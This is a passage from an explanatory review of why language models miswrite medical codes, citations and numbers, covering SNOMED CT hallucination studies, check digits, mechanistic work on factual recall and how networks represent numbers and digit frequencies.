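Hier and colleagues did not test this explanation, but adding the date of each entry to the regression could test it. They plan to test Mistral, whose 2023 model split numbers into single digits. If such a model also does better on codes with 000, grouping digits in threes cannot be the cause.

### Coding hospital records in SNOMED CT

HPO codes contain nothing that would reveal a wrong digit. SNOMED CT codes do, which makes the study by Born and colleagues useful for finding out how models miswrite codes. They used 272 hospital discharge summaries, of which 68 formed the test set, with about 24,000 links between phrases and reference codes. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 worked under four conditions:

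1. *Marked phrases.* The prompt listed the phrases, up to 50 at a time, and asked for a code for each. It offered no way to decline.
2. *Phrases by position.* The model had to find the phrases itself and give their exact character positions as well as their codes.
3. *Phrases by quotation.* The model had to find the phrases and quote them instead of counting characters.
4. *Retrieval.* The model found the phrases, software looked up the five SNOMED CT entries with the most similar names, and the model chose one.

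The table gives the results for marked phrases and retrieval. "Distinct codes" counts each code once, however often the model wrote it.

| | Nonexistent (all codes) | Nonexistent (distinct codes) | Malformed (distinct codes) | Retired (distinct codes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, marked phrases | 14.3% | 38.2% | 36.9% | 4.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, marked phrases | 13.6% | 34.5% | 34.1% | 4.5% |
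| Claude Sonnet 4.5, marked phrases | 19.3% | 52.5% | 51.5% | 4.0% |
| GPT-5.2, retrieval | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, retrieval | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, retrieval | 0.003% | 0.02% | 0.02% | 0.6% |

When the models had to find the phrases themselves without retrieval, 10.9% to 18.8% of their codes did not exist. Each model did slightly worse or about the same with marked phrases, perhaps because it could no longer skip the difficult ones.

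Retired codes are a separate problem because SNOMED CT keeps them in its files, marked as inactive. Born and colleagues note that training text may not indicate which edition a code belongs to, so a model can learn an outdated code as easily as a current one.

The models also mixed in codes from SNOMED CT's many extensions, which national health services and companies add for their own use. With marked phrases, Claude Opus 4.6 used codes from two extensions, one run by Britain's National Health Service and one by the American healthcare company Kaiser Permanente. GPT-5.2 used codes from eight. Across all the tests, the models invented about a dozen extensions.

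### Check digits

Nearly all the malformed codes ended in the wrong check digit. Book numbers (ISBNs) are a simple example of how such a digit works. The last digit brings the sum of the digits to a multiple of 10, with every second digit before it counted three times. For 125, the sum is 1 + 3 × 2 + 5 = 12, so the check digit is 8. If someone then writes 1358 instead of 1258, the total is 23, which is not a multiple of 10, so the error can be detected.

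SNOMED CT uses a more elaborate method devised by the Dutch mathematician Jacobus Verhoeff. It catches any error in a single digit and any swap of two neighbouring digits. For example, the code for a blood urea nitrogen test is 105011006. It is the only number from 105011000 to 105011009 with a valid check digit, so a blind guess at the last digit is wrong nine times in ten.

A model could get the check digit right by memorizing the whole code or by doing the calculation. The calculation uses every earlier digit, and the model would have to finish it while predicting the last token. If digits are split into groups of three, that token may also contain other digits. For example, the last token is 006 in 105011006 and 06 in the eight-digit code 89187006.

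Check digits also provide some evidence of where the false codes come from. Born and colleagues conclude that about a third of the nonexistent codes were malformed, but their tables imply a much higher share. In the nine tests without retrieval, there were 96% to 99% as many distinct malformed codes as distinct nonexistent codes. If the models had made up every digit at random, only about 90% of the codes would have been malformed.

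The excess suggests that many of the false codes are real ones with a single wrong digit, because Verhoeff's method catches every such error. But other errors that always fail the check, such as GPT-5.2's codes from LOINC, which contain a hyphen, would also produce an excess. Comparing each false code with the nearest real one would settle the question, but Born and colleagues do not report doing this.

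### What happens when the code is in the prompt

With retrieval, the models could copy codes from the list of five instead of recalling them. Each of the Claude models produced one nonexistent code in about 33,000, and GPT-5.2 produced none. A single miscopied digit always makes a code invalid, so copying errors are very unlikely to have gone unnoticed. Since these models can write long codes almost perfectly, their errors in the other tests must come mainly from what they recall, not from writing many digits in a row.

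Choosing the right code was still difficult, partly because the five candidates did not always include it. Born and colleagues measured the effect of retrieval in two ways and got opposite results. Character-by-character overlap with the reference codes rose from 5–9% when the models quoted phrases to 12–15% with retrieval. The F1 score, which combines the share of a model's answers that are right with the share of reference answers it finds, fell from 44–61% to 19–23%.

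The F1 scores without retrieval are hard to interpret. GPT-5.2 reached 72% precision when it had to find the phrases itself, but only 30% accuracy when the phrases were marked. Unless the phrases it found were mostly easy to code, the higher figure may reflect how well it found phrases more than how well it coded them.

Both measures also depend on the reference codes, many of which came from the rival system that the researchers' company, Emtelligent, sells. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the accuracy comparison. It does not affect the count of nonexistent codes, because anyone can check those against the official list.

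### Why common conditions did not get better codes

Born and colleagues found a correlation of only −0.04 between how common a medical concept is and how often the models gave it a nonexistent code, so frequency explained less than 0.2% of the variation. For the frequency of the phrases themselves, the correlation was even closer to zero and not statistically significant. This seems to contradict the finding by Hier and colleagues that models do better on codes they have seen more often.

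But these frequencies come from 100,000 discharge summaries, which the researchers annotated with their company's software. They measure how often doctors mention a concept, not how often its code appeared in the models' training data. For example, the phrases that produced the most false codes were mostly abbreviations for routine blood measurements, such as MCV and RDW, which are common in hospital records but usually appear there with a result and no SNOMED CT code. Hier and colleagues came closer to measuring the models' exposure to codes by counting them in published papers.

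The comparison also covers only nonexistent codes, so a real code for the wrong concept counts as a success. A model that became more accurate on common concepts by giving fewer of these wrong codes would show no improvement. Finally, an ordinary correlation is a poor measure when a few concepts are thousands of times more common than the rest, as they typically are in medical vocabulary.

Born and colleagues found slightly more nonexistent codes for more specific concepts, with a correlation of 0.09. They suggest that codes for general concepts appear more often in training text, which would fit the exposure account, but they did not measure this.

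## How facts are recalled inside the network

To write HP:0001251, the code for ataxia, a network has to produce digits that do not appear in the question. Most research on this process has studied simpler facts, such as the city where the Space Needle stands, but the results suggest why codes are harder to recall.

### From the subject to the answer

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for the point at which GPT-2 XL, an OpenAI model with 1.5 billion parameters, retrieves a fact. They ran prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown" three times:

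1. In the clean run, they recorded all the activations while the model predicted "Seattle".
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the tokens of "The Space Needle", which usually made the model lose the answer.
3. In the restoration run, they kept the noise but put back the clean activations at one position in one layer.

The *indirect effect* of those activations is the probability of "Seattle" in the restoration run minus its probability in the corrupted run. Over 1,000 facts, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the activations at the last token of the subject's name in layer 15 (of 48) raised it by 8.7 points. At that position, the output of the feed-forward layers accounted for up to 6.6 points and that of the attention layers for 1.6. Meng and colleagues concluded that feed-forward layers recall facts about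 the subject as soon as the network has processed its name.

They tested this by editing the weights of a single feed-forward layer, for instance to make the model say that the Space Needle is in Paris. Their method treats the layer as a table that maps a key (the subject) to a value (what the model recalls about it), and changes the weights slightly so that one key produces a new value. In a test on 10,000 facts, the edited models gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

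Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, followed the information from the subject to the answer. They used GPT-2 XL and the larger GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts per model that it completed correctly, such as "Beats Music is owned by". They describe three steps:

1. *Enrichment.* Early feed-forward layers add information about the subject at the last token of its name. In the upper layers, nearly half of the 50 tokens most strongly associated with this representation came from Wikipedia passages about the subject. Switching off ten early feed-forward layers cut that share by about 88%, compared with less than 30% for attention layers.
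2. *Relation.* Information from "is owned by" reaches the last position in the prompt, where the network predicts the next token. Blocking this flow lowered the probability of the right answer by 35% to 45%.
3. *Extraction.* At the last position, attention layers pick the answer out of the enriched subject. Blocking attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability by up to 60%.

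Extraction involves selecting an answer from many candidates. Just before extraction, the right answer ranked about 1,000th on average among the roughly 50,000 tokens that the subject's representation could point to.

Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024), in *Summing Up The Facts*, found that the network makes this selection by adding up contributions from several components. They gave Pythia-2.8B prompts such as "The Colosseum is in the country of" and measured how much each *attention head* (one of the parallel units in an attention layer) added to the score of each possible next token. Some heads attended to the subject and promoted words connected with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Others attended to the relation and promoted countries, including Italy and Spain, whatever the subject was. A few heads did both, and feed-forward layers promoted countries in general. "Italy" scored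 highest because all of these components raised its score, although many of them could not have singled it out alone.

The heads that read the subject also promote facts that are irrelevant to the question. Given the prompt "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one of these heads still raised the score of "basketball". This sum includes no check on whether an answer is true, and as Beckmann points out, the associations a model has learned can be wrong.

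Enrichment has been harder to explain. In the 2023 blog series *Fact Finding*, Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind studied how Pythia-2.8B looks up which sport each of 1,500 athletes plays. They narrowed the lookup down to five feed-forward layers with about 50,000 neurons but could not explain how those layers perform it.

### What later studies confirmed and changed

Experiments on newer models support the order of the steps. In *Relation Before Entity*, Agarwal (2026) copied the activations at the last position from one prompt into another in four open models with roughly 3 to 8 billion parameters. Suppose the model is asked for the capital of France. If activations from a question about the language of France make it answer "French", they control the relation. If activations from a question about the capital of Japan make it answer "Tokyo", they control the specific answer.

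Control over the relation began 10 to 16 layers earlier, in networks of 28 to 36 layers. Here, control begins once copying changes at least 40% of the answers. With a 50% threshold, the gap shrinks to 4 to 10 layers, but the order stays the same.

The network has information about France much earlier than this. In the early layers, copying the activations at the word "France" changed 90% to 100% of the answers, while copying those at the last position changed about 2%. In the late layers the pattern reversed. In some middle layers, then, the last position determines the kind of answer but not the specific answer. If codes work the same way, the network is ready to write an HPO code before it has retrieved any particular digits, so it can still produce a well-formed code if retrieval fails.

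Later work gives less support to the idea that a fact has a single location. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B with prompts such as "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They looked for sets of layers that could, on their own, build a representation of the name from which the model could answer "German". To test a set, they replaced the activations at the name in all other layers with those from a prompt about someone else. Most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most also had at least one deeper backup set. This may explain why, as other researchers found in 2023, the best place to edit a fact is often not where causal tracing locates it.

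Model families may also differ. In *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025) repeated the earlier experiments on 17 models. GPT and Llama models relied on early feed-forward layers, as expected, but Qwen models and DeepSeek models built on Qwen relied more on early attention layers. The evidence for Qwen is mixed, because restoring the early attention activations had a large effect but corrupting them again hardly reduced it. The researchers decided the question with another method, which switches layers off entirely. The four models they present in detail have at most 1.5 billion parameters.

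### The geometric account

In the usual picture, the weights of the feed-forward layers work like a lookup table, and the table has to grow with the number of facts. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, propose that a network can store the facts in the representations of the subjects instead. They consider N subjects with R relations each, so there are N × R facts, and prove that a transformer with one layer can recall all of them if its embeddings have

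d = 6R log N + 1

dimensions. Each subject's embedding is a combination of the answers to all R questions about it. A small feed-forward network then uses the relation in the prompt to select one of them. The facts still take up about as much space in total, because every subject needs its own embedding, but the part that does the selecting can stay small.

The researchers then trained small transformers on 4,096 subjects with up to 16 relations. They assigned the answers at random, so these facts were as arbitrary as HPO codes. Models with at least 128 dimensions learned all of the facts. To find out what the feed-forward network had learned, the researchers froze it and rewrote the embeddings to contain a new set of facts. The frozen network selected many of the new answers correctly, so it had learned a general method of selection.

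In models with too few dimensions, 78% to 84% of errors were answers that were true of the right subject but belonged to another relation, which would happen only 0.37% of the time by chance. Some of the other errors were answers for a subject with a similar embedding. The right answer usually still ranked near the top, with a median rank of three among 4,096 in one of the models.

Ravfogel and colleagues found these errors in tiny networks with one-token answers, and they leave the question of whether large models fail the same way to future work. Errors in medical codes can look similar, but that does not show that they have the same cause. When asked for the SNOMED CT code of MCV, GPT-5.2 gave its LOINC code, which is the right subject with the wrong relation. Giving ataxia the code for seizure would confuse two neighbouring subjects.

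They did find traces of the same structure in large models. Probes that used only the activations at the subject's last token could often predict the first token of the answer. For facts the models knew, the probes ranked the right token first 53% to 55% of the time, compared with 14% to 18% for always guessing the most common answer. This shows that the activations contain the information in a simple form, but it doesn't show that the models use it.

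### Why general answers are easier to recall

None of these experiments compares a general answer with an arbitrary code, so the explanation that follows is an inference from the mechanism.

Suppose someone asks which part of the brain ataxia usually comes from. The relation in the question makes the names of brain regions more likely. The model's representation of ataxia includes associations with unsteady walking, slurred speech and poor balance, which also occur in texts about the cerebellum. Each contribution may be weak, but together they favour the word "cerebellum".

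When the question is about the code, the relation can still promote three-digit groups, especially 000. But nothing the model has learned about walking or speech favours 125 over 126. Only a specific association can do that, and the network needs another to produce the final 1.

A simple calculation shows how strong the association has to be. Suppose M tokens have the same score, and the network then adds x to the score of the right one. The function that converts scores into probabilities gives it a probability of

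P = eˣ / (eˣ + M − 1)

The correct token reaches 50% probability when x = ln(M − 1), which is 2.2 for ten brain regions and 6.9 for 1,000 groups of three digits. The one association for 125 therefore has to be about three times as strong as all the contributions to "cerebellum" combined. Greedy decoding lowers the strength needed but does not remove the difference, because if the scores of the wrong tokens vary at random, the highest of 999 is about 3.2 standard deviations above their average, compared with about 1.5 for the highest of nine.

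The team at Google DeepMind also distinguishes *pure memorization*, in which known examples do not help with new ones, from *memorization with rules of thumb*, in which they help somewhat. Knowing that LeBron James plays for the Los Angeles Lakers does not help a learner work out which team Donovan Mitchell plays for. Most English plurals end in "s", but a learner has to memorize exceptions such as "children". Learning HPO codes is close to pure memorization, whereas gene symbols follow rules of thumb. This fits the fine-tuning results of Pericharla and colleagues, in which training on some identifiers helped with others only for genes.

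Pure memorization may also benefit less from the rest of the training text. *Understanding Memorization via Loss Curvature*, a paper from the interpretability company Goodfire, reports that memorized content depends on directions in the weights that matter for very few examples, while general abilities depend on directions shared by many. If that holds for codes, a million pages about movement disorders would do little to strengthen the link between ataxia and 0001251.

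The mechanism still allows a network to learn arbitrary codes. Ravfogel and colleagues trained small transformers that memorized up to 65,536 arbitrary facts perfectly. But if a code is rare in the training text, the one association that could produce it stays weak, and little else in the network can compensate.

### Answers of more than one token

Most studies of recall look only at the first token of the answer. Geva and colleagues, for example, count "Wash" as the answer when the full word is "Washington". This may be good enough for names but would be misleading for HPO codes. In a third of all codes, the first token after "HP:" is 000, so a model could pass such a test on those codes by learning only the most common beginning.

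*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) compares facts whose answers have one, two or three tokens, using a tool that turns each layer's activations into a provisional prediction. One-token answers first appeared at layer 15 in Pythia-6.9B and layer 20 in Llama 3 8B. The first token of a longer answer first appeared at layer 25 in both models, but the tokens after it appeared at much earlier layers. The paper suggests that the first token is harder because the model also has to anticipate the rest of the answer. Another possible reason is that common words tend to have a token of their own, so longer answers are more often rare names.

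The later tokens of a code may not get easier to predict in the same way, because 000 has thousands of likely continuations while "Wash" has few. Each time the model writes a token, the last position moves forward, and the network has to extract the next token from what it has stored about ataxia.

What a model has already written can affect what it recalls next. Yan and Jia (2025) studied questions with several answers, such as the cities of a country, in *Promote, Suppress, Iterate*. They found that models use both the subject and their own previous answers to recall the whole set, then suppress the answers they have already given. The experiments tested lists rather than the parts of a single answer, but if earlier pieces of a code also serve as cues, a wrong first piece could lead the model to recall a wrong second one.

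### Which parts of a reference go wrong

Bibliographic references allow a more direct test because they combine words and numbers, and most of their fields are several tokens long. In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Yuefei Chen and colleagues at Rutgers University had nine open-weight models write 108,000 references from memory. The prompts covered 50 computer-science topics and eight citation styles, and each asked for 5, 10 or 15 references. The table shows the percentage of correct entries when the models were asked for 15.

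| Field | Average of the nine models | Range | Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 31% | 22–41% | 41% |
| Title | 30% | 11–40% | 40% |
| Journal or conference | 24% | 13–39% | 39% |
| DOI | 24% | 6–54% | 54% |
| Authors | 9% | 3–13% | 13% |
| All five correct | 3% | 0.4–8% | 8% |

Author lists were the least accurate field in every model, and DOIs were the second least accurate in six of the nine. Citation style changed accuracy by less than four percentage points. The first two references in each answer were more accurate than the rest, perhaps because models start with the papers they recall best. Models given extra training on DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning generally did worse. One of them got all five fields right in 0.4% of its references, compared with 2.9% for an ordinary version of the same model.

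The figures for DOIs may be too high. If a reference included a DOI, the software looked it up in OpenAlex, a public database of research papers, and labelled each field. The paper does not explain what the DOI had to match. If the software compared it with the record it had retrieved, any DOI that led to a real paper counted as correct, even if it was the wrong paper. GPT-5.4-mini then searched the web to recheck references that had fully or partly failed, which may have caught some of these cases. Two experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled labels, but the paper gives no separate figure for DOIs.

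Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct got 53.5% of the DOIs right but only 40.2% of the titles, so at least 13.3% of its references had a DOI counted as correct and a wrong title. Some of these may be real papers with a garbled title, but others may have DOIs that belong to unrelated papers. This can easily happen with preprints, whose DOIs can end in a serial number. Preprint servers number papers in sequence, so an invented number often belongs to a real paper.

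This problem cannot explain why author lists were less accurate than titles, since looking up the wrong paper would make both appear wrong. So a field made of words can be harder than one made of digits, and the year, which is all digits, was the most accurate field on average. That is strong evidence against digits themselves being the problem, and it fits the account of recall above, in which difficulty depends on how many specific associations an answer needs. A year has few plausible values, but an author list needs a separate association for almost every name. It is uncertain whether author lists are also harder than DOIs, because of the doubts about scoring and because Linardon and colleagues found the opposite for GPT-4o.

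Chen and colleagues then fed the finished references back into Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and trained a separate probe for each field to tell correct entries from wrong ones using the model's activations. They measured success by the AUC, the probability that a probe gives a wrong entry a higher error score than a correct one, which is 0.5 for guessing. The probes scored between 0.81 and 0.92 on the field they were trained on, but only 0.46 to 0.59 on other fields.

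The researchers conclude that the network represents errors in each field differently. But the text of the fields also differs, so a probe trained on names might fail on DOIs even if the network had a common signal of uncertainty. The paper reports no comparison with a classifier given only the text, the control that Kazei recommends. When the researchers repeated the test on Mistral-Small-24B, the probes transferred noticeably better between fields, so the separation is at least partly specific to Qwen. The researchers applied the probes to entries that the model had already written, so the results do not show that an error can be detected before the model writes it.

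To find out which neurons contribute to the errors, the researchers calculated each neuron's share of its feed-forward layer's output:

share = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here a is the neuron's activation, w is the list of weights through which the neuron affects the output, and y is the layer's whole output. From about 1.77 million neurons, the researchers selected those whose share reliably predicted an error in a particular citation field. This left 224 neurons for titles, 129 for years, 78 for authors, 51 for journals and conferences, and 30 for DOIs. When they shuffled the labels as a check, the procedure selected no neurons.

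They then had the model write new references while they switched these neurons off or multiplied their activations by four. As a control, they switched off equal numbers of random neurons. Each row of the table gives the accuracy of one field when they changed the neurons selected for that field.

| Field | Unchanged | Selected neurons off | Random neurons off | Selected neurons × 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
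| Title | 76.3% | 82.8% | 59.9% | 4.7% |
| Authors | 17.5% | 23.7% | 15.3% | 8.5% |
| Year | 48.5% | 46.5% | 40.8% | 27.7% |
| Journal or conference | 41.2% | 35.1% | 35.2% | 31.6% |
| DOI | 54.6% | 55.2% | 49.1% | 38.1% |

Switching off the selected neurons improved titles and authors by about six percentage points each, left DOIs almost unchanged and made the other two fields worse. Each condition had only about 100 references, so a six-point gain could easily be chance. The paper emphasizes that switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of the five fields (p = 0.062). Much of that difference comes from the harm done by switching off random neurons, which was surprisingly large for such a tiny fraction of the network.

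Amplifying the neurons lowered accuracy in all five fields (p = 0.031), but the researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so some of the harm may be general damage. Amplifying the title neurons, for instance, also reduced accuracy in every other field to between 0% and 11%. Amplifying the DOI neurons cut DOI accuracy by 16.5 points, while accuracy in the other four fields rose by 4 to 11 points. This is the study's best evidence that some neurons affect DOIs in particular, though it comes from a single small test with an uncertain scoring rule. The search covered only feed-forward neurons, and much of the recall may happen in attention layers if Choe and colleagues are right about Qwen models.

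## Why a model can know a number's size and miss its digits

If a town has 48,300 people and a model says 47,000, the exact figure is wrong but the size is about right. Probes suggest that networks represent a number in two ways at once, one that gives its approximate size and one that gives its digits, which could explain this kind of error.

### Two representations of one number

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, read the size of a number x off a network's activations with a simple linear formula:

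log₂ x ≈ w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations at the number's last token, and the probe learns w and b from examples. For Mistral-7B, a small open model, half of the estimates on artificial prompts were within 2.3% of the true value. For 48,300, an error of 2.3% in either direction gives a range of about 47,200 to 49,400, which contains about 2,200 whole numbers. Because the error grows in proportion to the number, a probe this accurate could identify whole numbers exactly only up to about 20. In the text of scientific papers, the typical error was 19%, which gives a range of about 40,600 to 57,500 for the same number.

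Digits need a different formula. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to place each digit t on a circle, like the hours on a clock with ten hours:

circle(t) = (cos(2πt/10), sin(2πt/10))

The digits of 48,300 then sit at 144°, 288°, 108°, 0° and 0°. The researchers tested this on numbers up to 2,000 in Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The probes got every digit right for 91% to 92% of the numbers they had not seen in training. When the researchers instead used one circle with 2,000 positions, the probes found the right number less than 1% of the time.

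| | Size | Digits |
|---|---|---|
| What the network holds for 48,300 | about 15.56 | positions for 4, 8, 3, 0 and 0 |
| What this preserves | 48,300 is close to 48,000 and far from 483 | each digit exactly |
| What this loses | all but the first digit or two | closeness in value: 49,999 and 50,000 have no digit in common |
| Result of a small error | 47,200 or 49,400 | 48,400, but just as easily 58,300 |

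Llama 3 8B makes the kind of error shown in the table's last column. When it added several numbers, about 80% of its wrong answers had just one wrong digit, often not the last one. If the right answer was 833, it was more likely to write 633 or 823 than 831 or 834.

Other researchers describe the two representations as parts of one formula. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, model the activations for a number a as a combination of a itself and the pairs

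cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

With only the term a, the formula would describe a line. The circles turn it into a kind of spiral, which the researchers call a generalized helix. Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network* explains the circles as remainders after division. The number 17 is at position 1 on the circle for 2, position 2 on the circle for 5, position 7 on the circle for 10 and position 17 on the circle for 100. The smaller circles help because positions on a large circle are close together and easy to confuse. On the circle for 2, for example, 17 is at a different position from 16 and 18.

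Kantamneni and Tegmark's formula uses the number itself, whereas the probe for size uses its logarithm. Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, argues that the two findings are compatible because a logarithmic curve looks almost straight over a short range. He compared two models' activations for 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000, and for durations and distances. A logarithmic scale fitted better than a linear one in all 16 of the later layers he examined. The result also depends on the statistical technique, since *Number Representations in LLMs* (2025) found the same compression of large numbers with one technique but not with another.

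### Numbers that are already in the prompt

Most of this evidence comes from numbers that the model has just read. Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers*, tested how well the periodic representation holds up in ordinary text, including medical texts and recipes. Their probe gives each whole number r from 0 to 999 a score and picks the highest:

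score(r) = Σ zₖ aₖ sin(fₖ r + φₖ)

The probe computes each zₖ from the activations and learns the height aₖ, frequency fₖ and starting point φₖ of each wave. Across six models from three families, it usually identified the exact number more than 90% of the time when tested on numbers that were not in its training data. It did worst in the first and last layers.

Longer numbers span several tokens, so the researchers also checked how much of a number the network has gathered by the number's last token. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probe recovered the second-to-last token 99% of the time. Accuracy dropped quickly for numbers longer than three tokens and was close to zero for the fifth token back. Attention can still retrieve those digits from the earlier tokens, so the model hadn't necessarily lost them. A general-purpose tool for reading activations recovered much less from the same numbers, so an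 apparent loss can also be a failure of the probe.

A periodic pattern alone does not prove that a network can tell digits apart. Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Convergent Evolution*, found patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers in every language model they examined, and also in a plain count of how often each number occurs in text. They trained an LSTM, an older type of network, on the same text as a transformer. The LSTM's periodic pattern was stronger, but a probe could read the last digit from it no better than chance. On the transformer, the probe scored 85 on a scale from 0 (chance) to 100. That score fell to chance when the researchers replaced each number in the training text with a random one, preserving only how often each number occurred. Networks therefore seem to learn usable digits from the text around numbers rather than from their frequency.

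Experiments that alter these representations show that models use them, at least in arithmetic. Levy and Geva changed the activations for a number to shift one of its digits by five, for example to turn 375 into 325. The model then wrote exactly the intended number 10% to 15% of the time, compared with 0.1% after a random change, and came close about half the time. Štefánik and colleagues corrected up to 30% of multiplication errors and 42% of division errors by pushing the activations towards the pattern for the right answer. They had to know the right answer to do this, so the result shows that the pattern influences the output but doesn't show that the model had worked out the answer.

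A model can also fail to make good use of a number it represents well. Yuchi and colleagues asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters questions such as "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?" The models answered correctly 50% to 70% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But a probe on the activations at the end of the question identified the larger number 94% to 99% of the time. GPT-4.1, whose activations are not public, answered 94% correctly.

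The paper's title attributes this gap to knowledge that the models cannot express, but the comparison favours the probes. Each probe learned from 8,000 comparisons, while the models saw one worked example. Two models almost always chose the second number, apparently copying the position of the right answer in that example. When the researchers fine-tuned the models on the same comparisons, their average accuracy rose from 57% to 92%. Adding the probe's accuracy as a second training goal raised the average to 95%, although one model got slightly worse. The activations contained the information, but much of the gap arose because the models had not learned the task.

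Cacioli reports a similar mismatch. Llama could judge which of two quantities was larger when they differed by about 20%, but Mistral showed no such threshold, and both models were at chance with durations and distances. Yet both models' activations were arranged by size in all of these cases.

### Numbers recalled from memory

When someone asks for a town's population, the prompt contains no number, so the network has to get one from its weights. Heinzerling and Inui (2024) studied this harder case in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*. They asked Llama 2 13B for a numerical fact, such as a birth year, a population or an elevation, about each of 1,000 well-known people or places. They trained a probe to predict the model's answer from its activations at the name, before the model had written any digits.

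Using only a few directions in the network's activations, the probe explained 91% of the variation (R²) in birth years, at least 79% for deaths, populations and coordinates, and 43% for elevations. These figures measure how well the probe predicted the model's answers, correct or not.

An R² of 0.91 leaves a typical error of √(1 − 0.91), or 30%, of the standard deviation of the data. If the birth years had a standard deviation of 100 years, the probe would typically be off by about 30 years, which is accurate enough to place someone in roughly the right era but not to give the exact year. However, this method can detect only straight-line patterns, so it would miss digits encoded on circles even if the network had already retrieved them.

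Heinzerling and Inui also changed the activations along these directions. As they strengthened one edit, the model's answer for the philosopher Karl Popper's birth year moved from 1902, which is correct, to 1929, 1957 and 1968. Without edits, the model gave the population of the German town of Zittau as 40,000. Edits one way lowered the answer to 25,000 and then 12,000, while edits the opposite way raised it to 1.3 billion and then 7.5 billion.

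The Zittau answers jumped between round figures rather than increasing smoothly, and the two largest are close to the populations of India and the world in the late 2010s. It seems that the edit set an approximate size and the model filled in a familiar number of about that size. One example cannot establish this, but it matches the pattern of a correct size with wrong digits.

The way training text repeats facts could produce the same pattern. One page may give a town's population as 48,300, another as 47,900 from an earlier census, and a third as "about 50,000". All three support roughly the same size, as do phrases without numbers, such as "small town". But their digits differ, and only the first supports an 8 followed by a 3. Many weak associations add up to a size, whereas each exact digit depends on a specific association.

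### Why wrong numbers tend to start with 1

If recall supplies only a size, or nothing at all, something else has to decide the digits. One candidate is how common each digit is. In many collections of real figures, the first digit d occurs with probability

P(d) = log₁₀(1 + 1/d)

Under Benford's law, the first digit is 1 in 30.1% of numbers, 2 in 17.6% and 9 in only 4.6%. Shao, Lu and Yang (2025), in *Benford's Curse*, found that digits in the training text of OLMo 2, an open model, closely follow this pattern. Cacioli found that six million whole numbers from web pages match it to within one or two percentage points.

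To test whether models reproduce the pattern, Shao and colleagues built seven kinds of arithmetic problem whose answers contain each digit from 0 to 9 equally often. All six open models they tested wrote too many small digits. In Mistral-7B's answers, 1 often made up more than 12% of the digits instead of 10%, and 8 and 9 were too rare. The imbalance was much greater at the first wrong digit of an incorrect answer, where it resembled Benford's law. A model's bias toward common digits therefore seems to matter most when its calculation fails.

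The researchers traced this preference to the last layers of the network. When they converted each layer's activations into provisional predictions, the digit 1 often had no advantage in the middle layers but gained one near the end. In those late layers, the preference followed the feed-forward output much more closely than the attention output. The researchers also scored how strongly each feed-forward neuron favours each digit. The summed scores for the whole network had a correlation of 0.95 with how often the digits occur in training text, though the correlation is based on only about ten values.

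They then switched off the 0.01% of neurons that most favoured the digit 1, but only while the model was writing digits. The table averages their results over four kinds of problem. The last column is calculated from the change in overall accuracy.

| Model | Share of 1s before | Share of 1s after | Answers newly right | Answers newly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14.0% | 10.2% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
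| Mistral 7B | 15.9% | 11.0% | 1.0% | 1.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.7% | 13.7% | 4.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 13.4% | 12.5% | 1.7% | 1.6% |

The intervention made 1s less common in every model but hardly changed accuracy, because it broke almost as many answers as it fixed. Shao and colleagues see the corrected answers as evidence that the preference causes some errors, and individual examples support this. In one, a model dividing 5,240 by 524 miscopied 5,240 as 5,241, but copied it correctly with the neurons off. They concede that they have not shown the training text causes the preference, which would require changing that text.

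These were calculations, so applying the result to recall is an inference. The inference fits training experiments by Zucchet and colleagues, in which models learned how common each value was before they learned which value belonged to whom. A network with no information about a number can do no better than follow those frequencies. Guessing 1 as the first digit of an unknown population would be right about 30% of the time, compared with 11% for a random digit from 1 to 9. Removing the preference would not supply the missing fact, which may be why accuracy barely changed.

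The preference for 1 causes errors when recall is weak. Suppose the right first digit is 9, and the network adds x to its score. For 9 to match 1, x must be at least ln(30.1/4.6), or about 1.9. If x is smaller, the model still writes 1 under greedy decoding. If the right digit is 1, the model needs no association to write it. Knowing the number's size helps the model avoid a wrong 1, since a population between 80,000 and 100,000 cannot start with that digit.

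Benford's law is less useful for later digits because it predicts a nearly even spread. The second digit, for example, is 0 in 12.0% of numbers and 9 in 8.5%. When a model doesn't know these digits, its default is more likely to be a round number. People write 48,000 more often than 48,317, and the populations Llama 2 gave for Zittau were all round.

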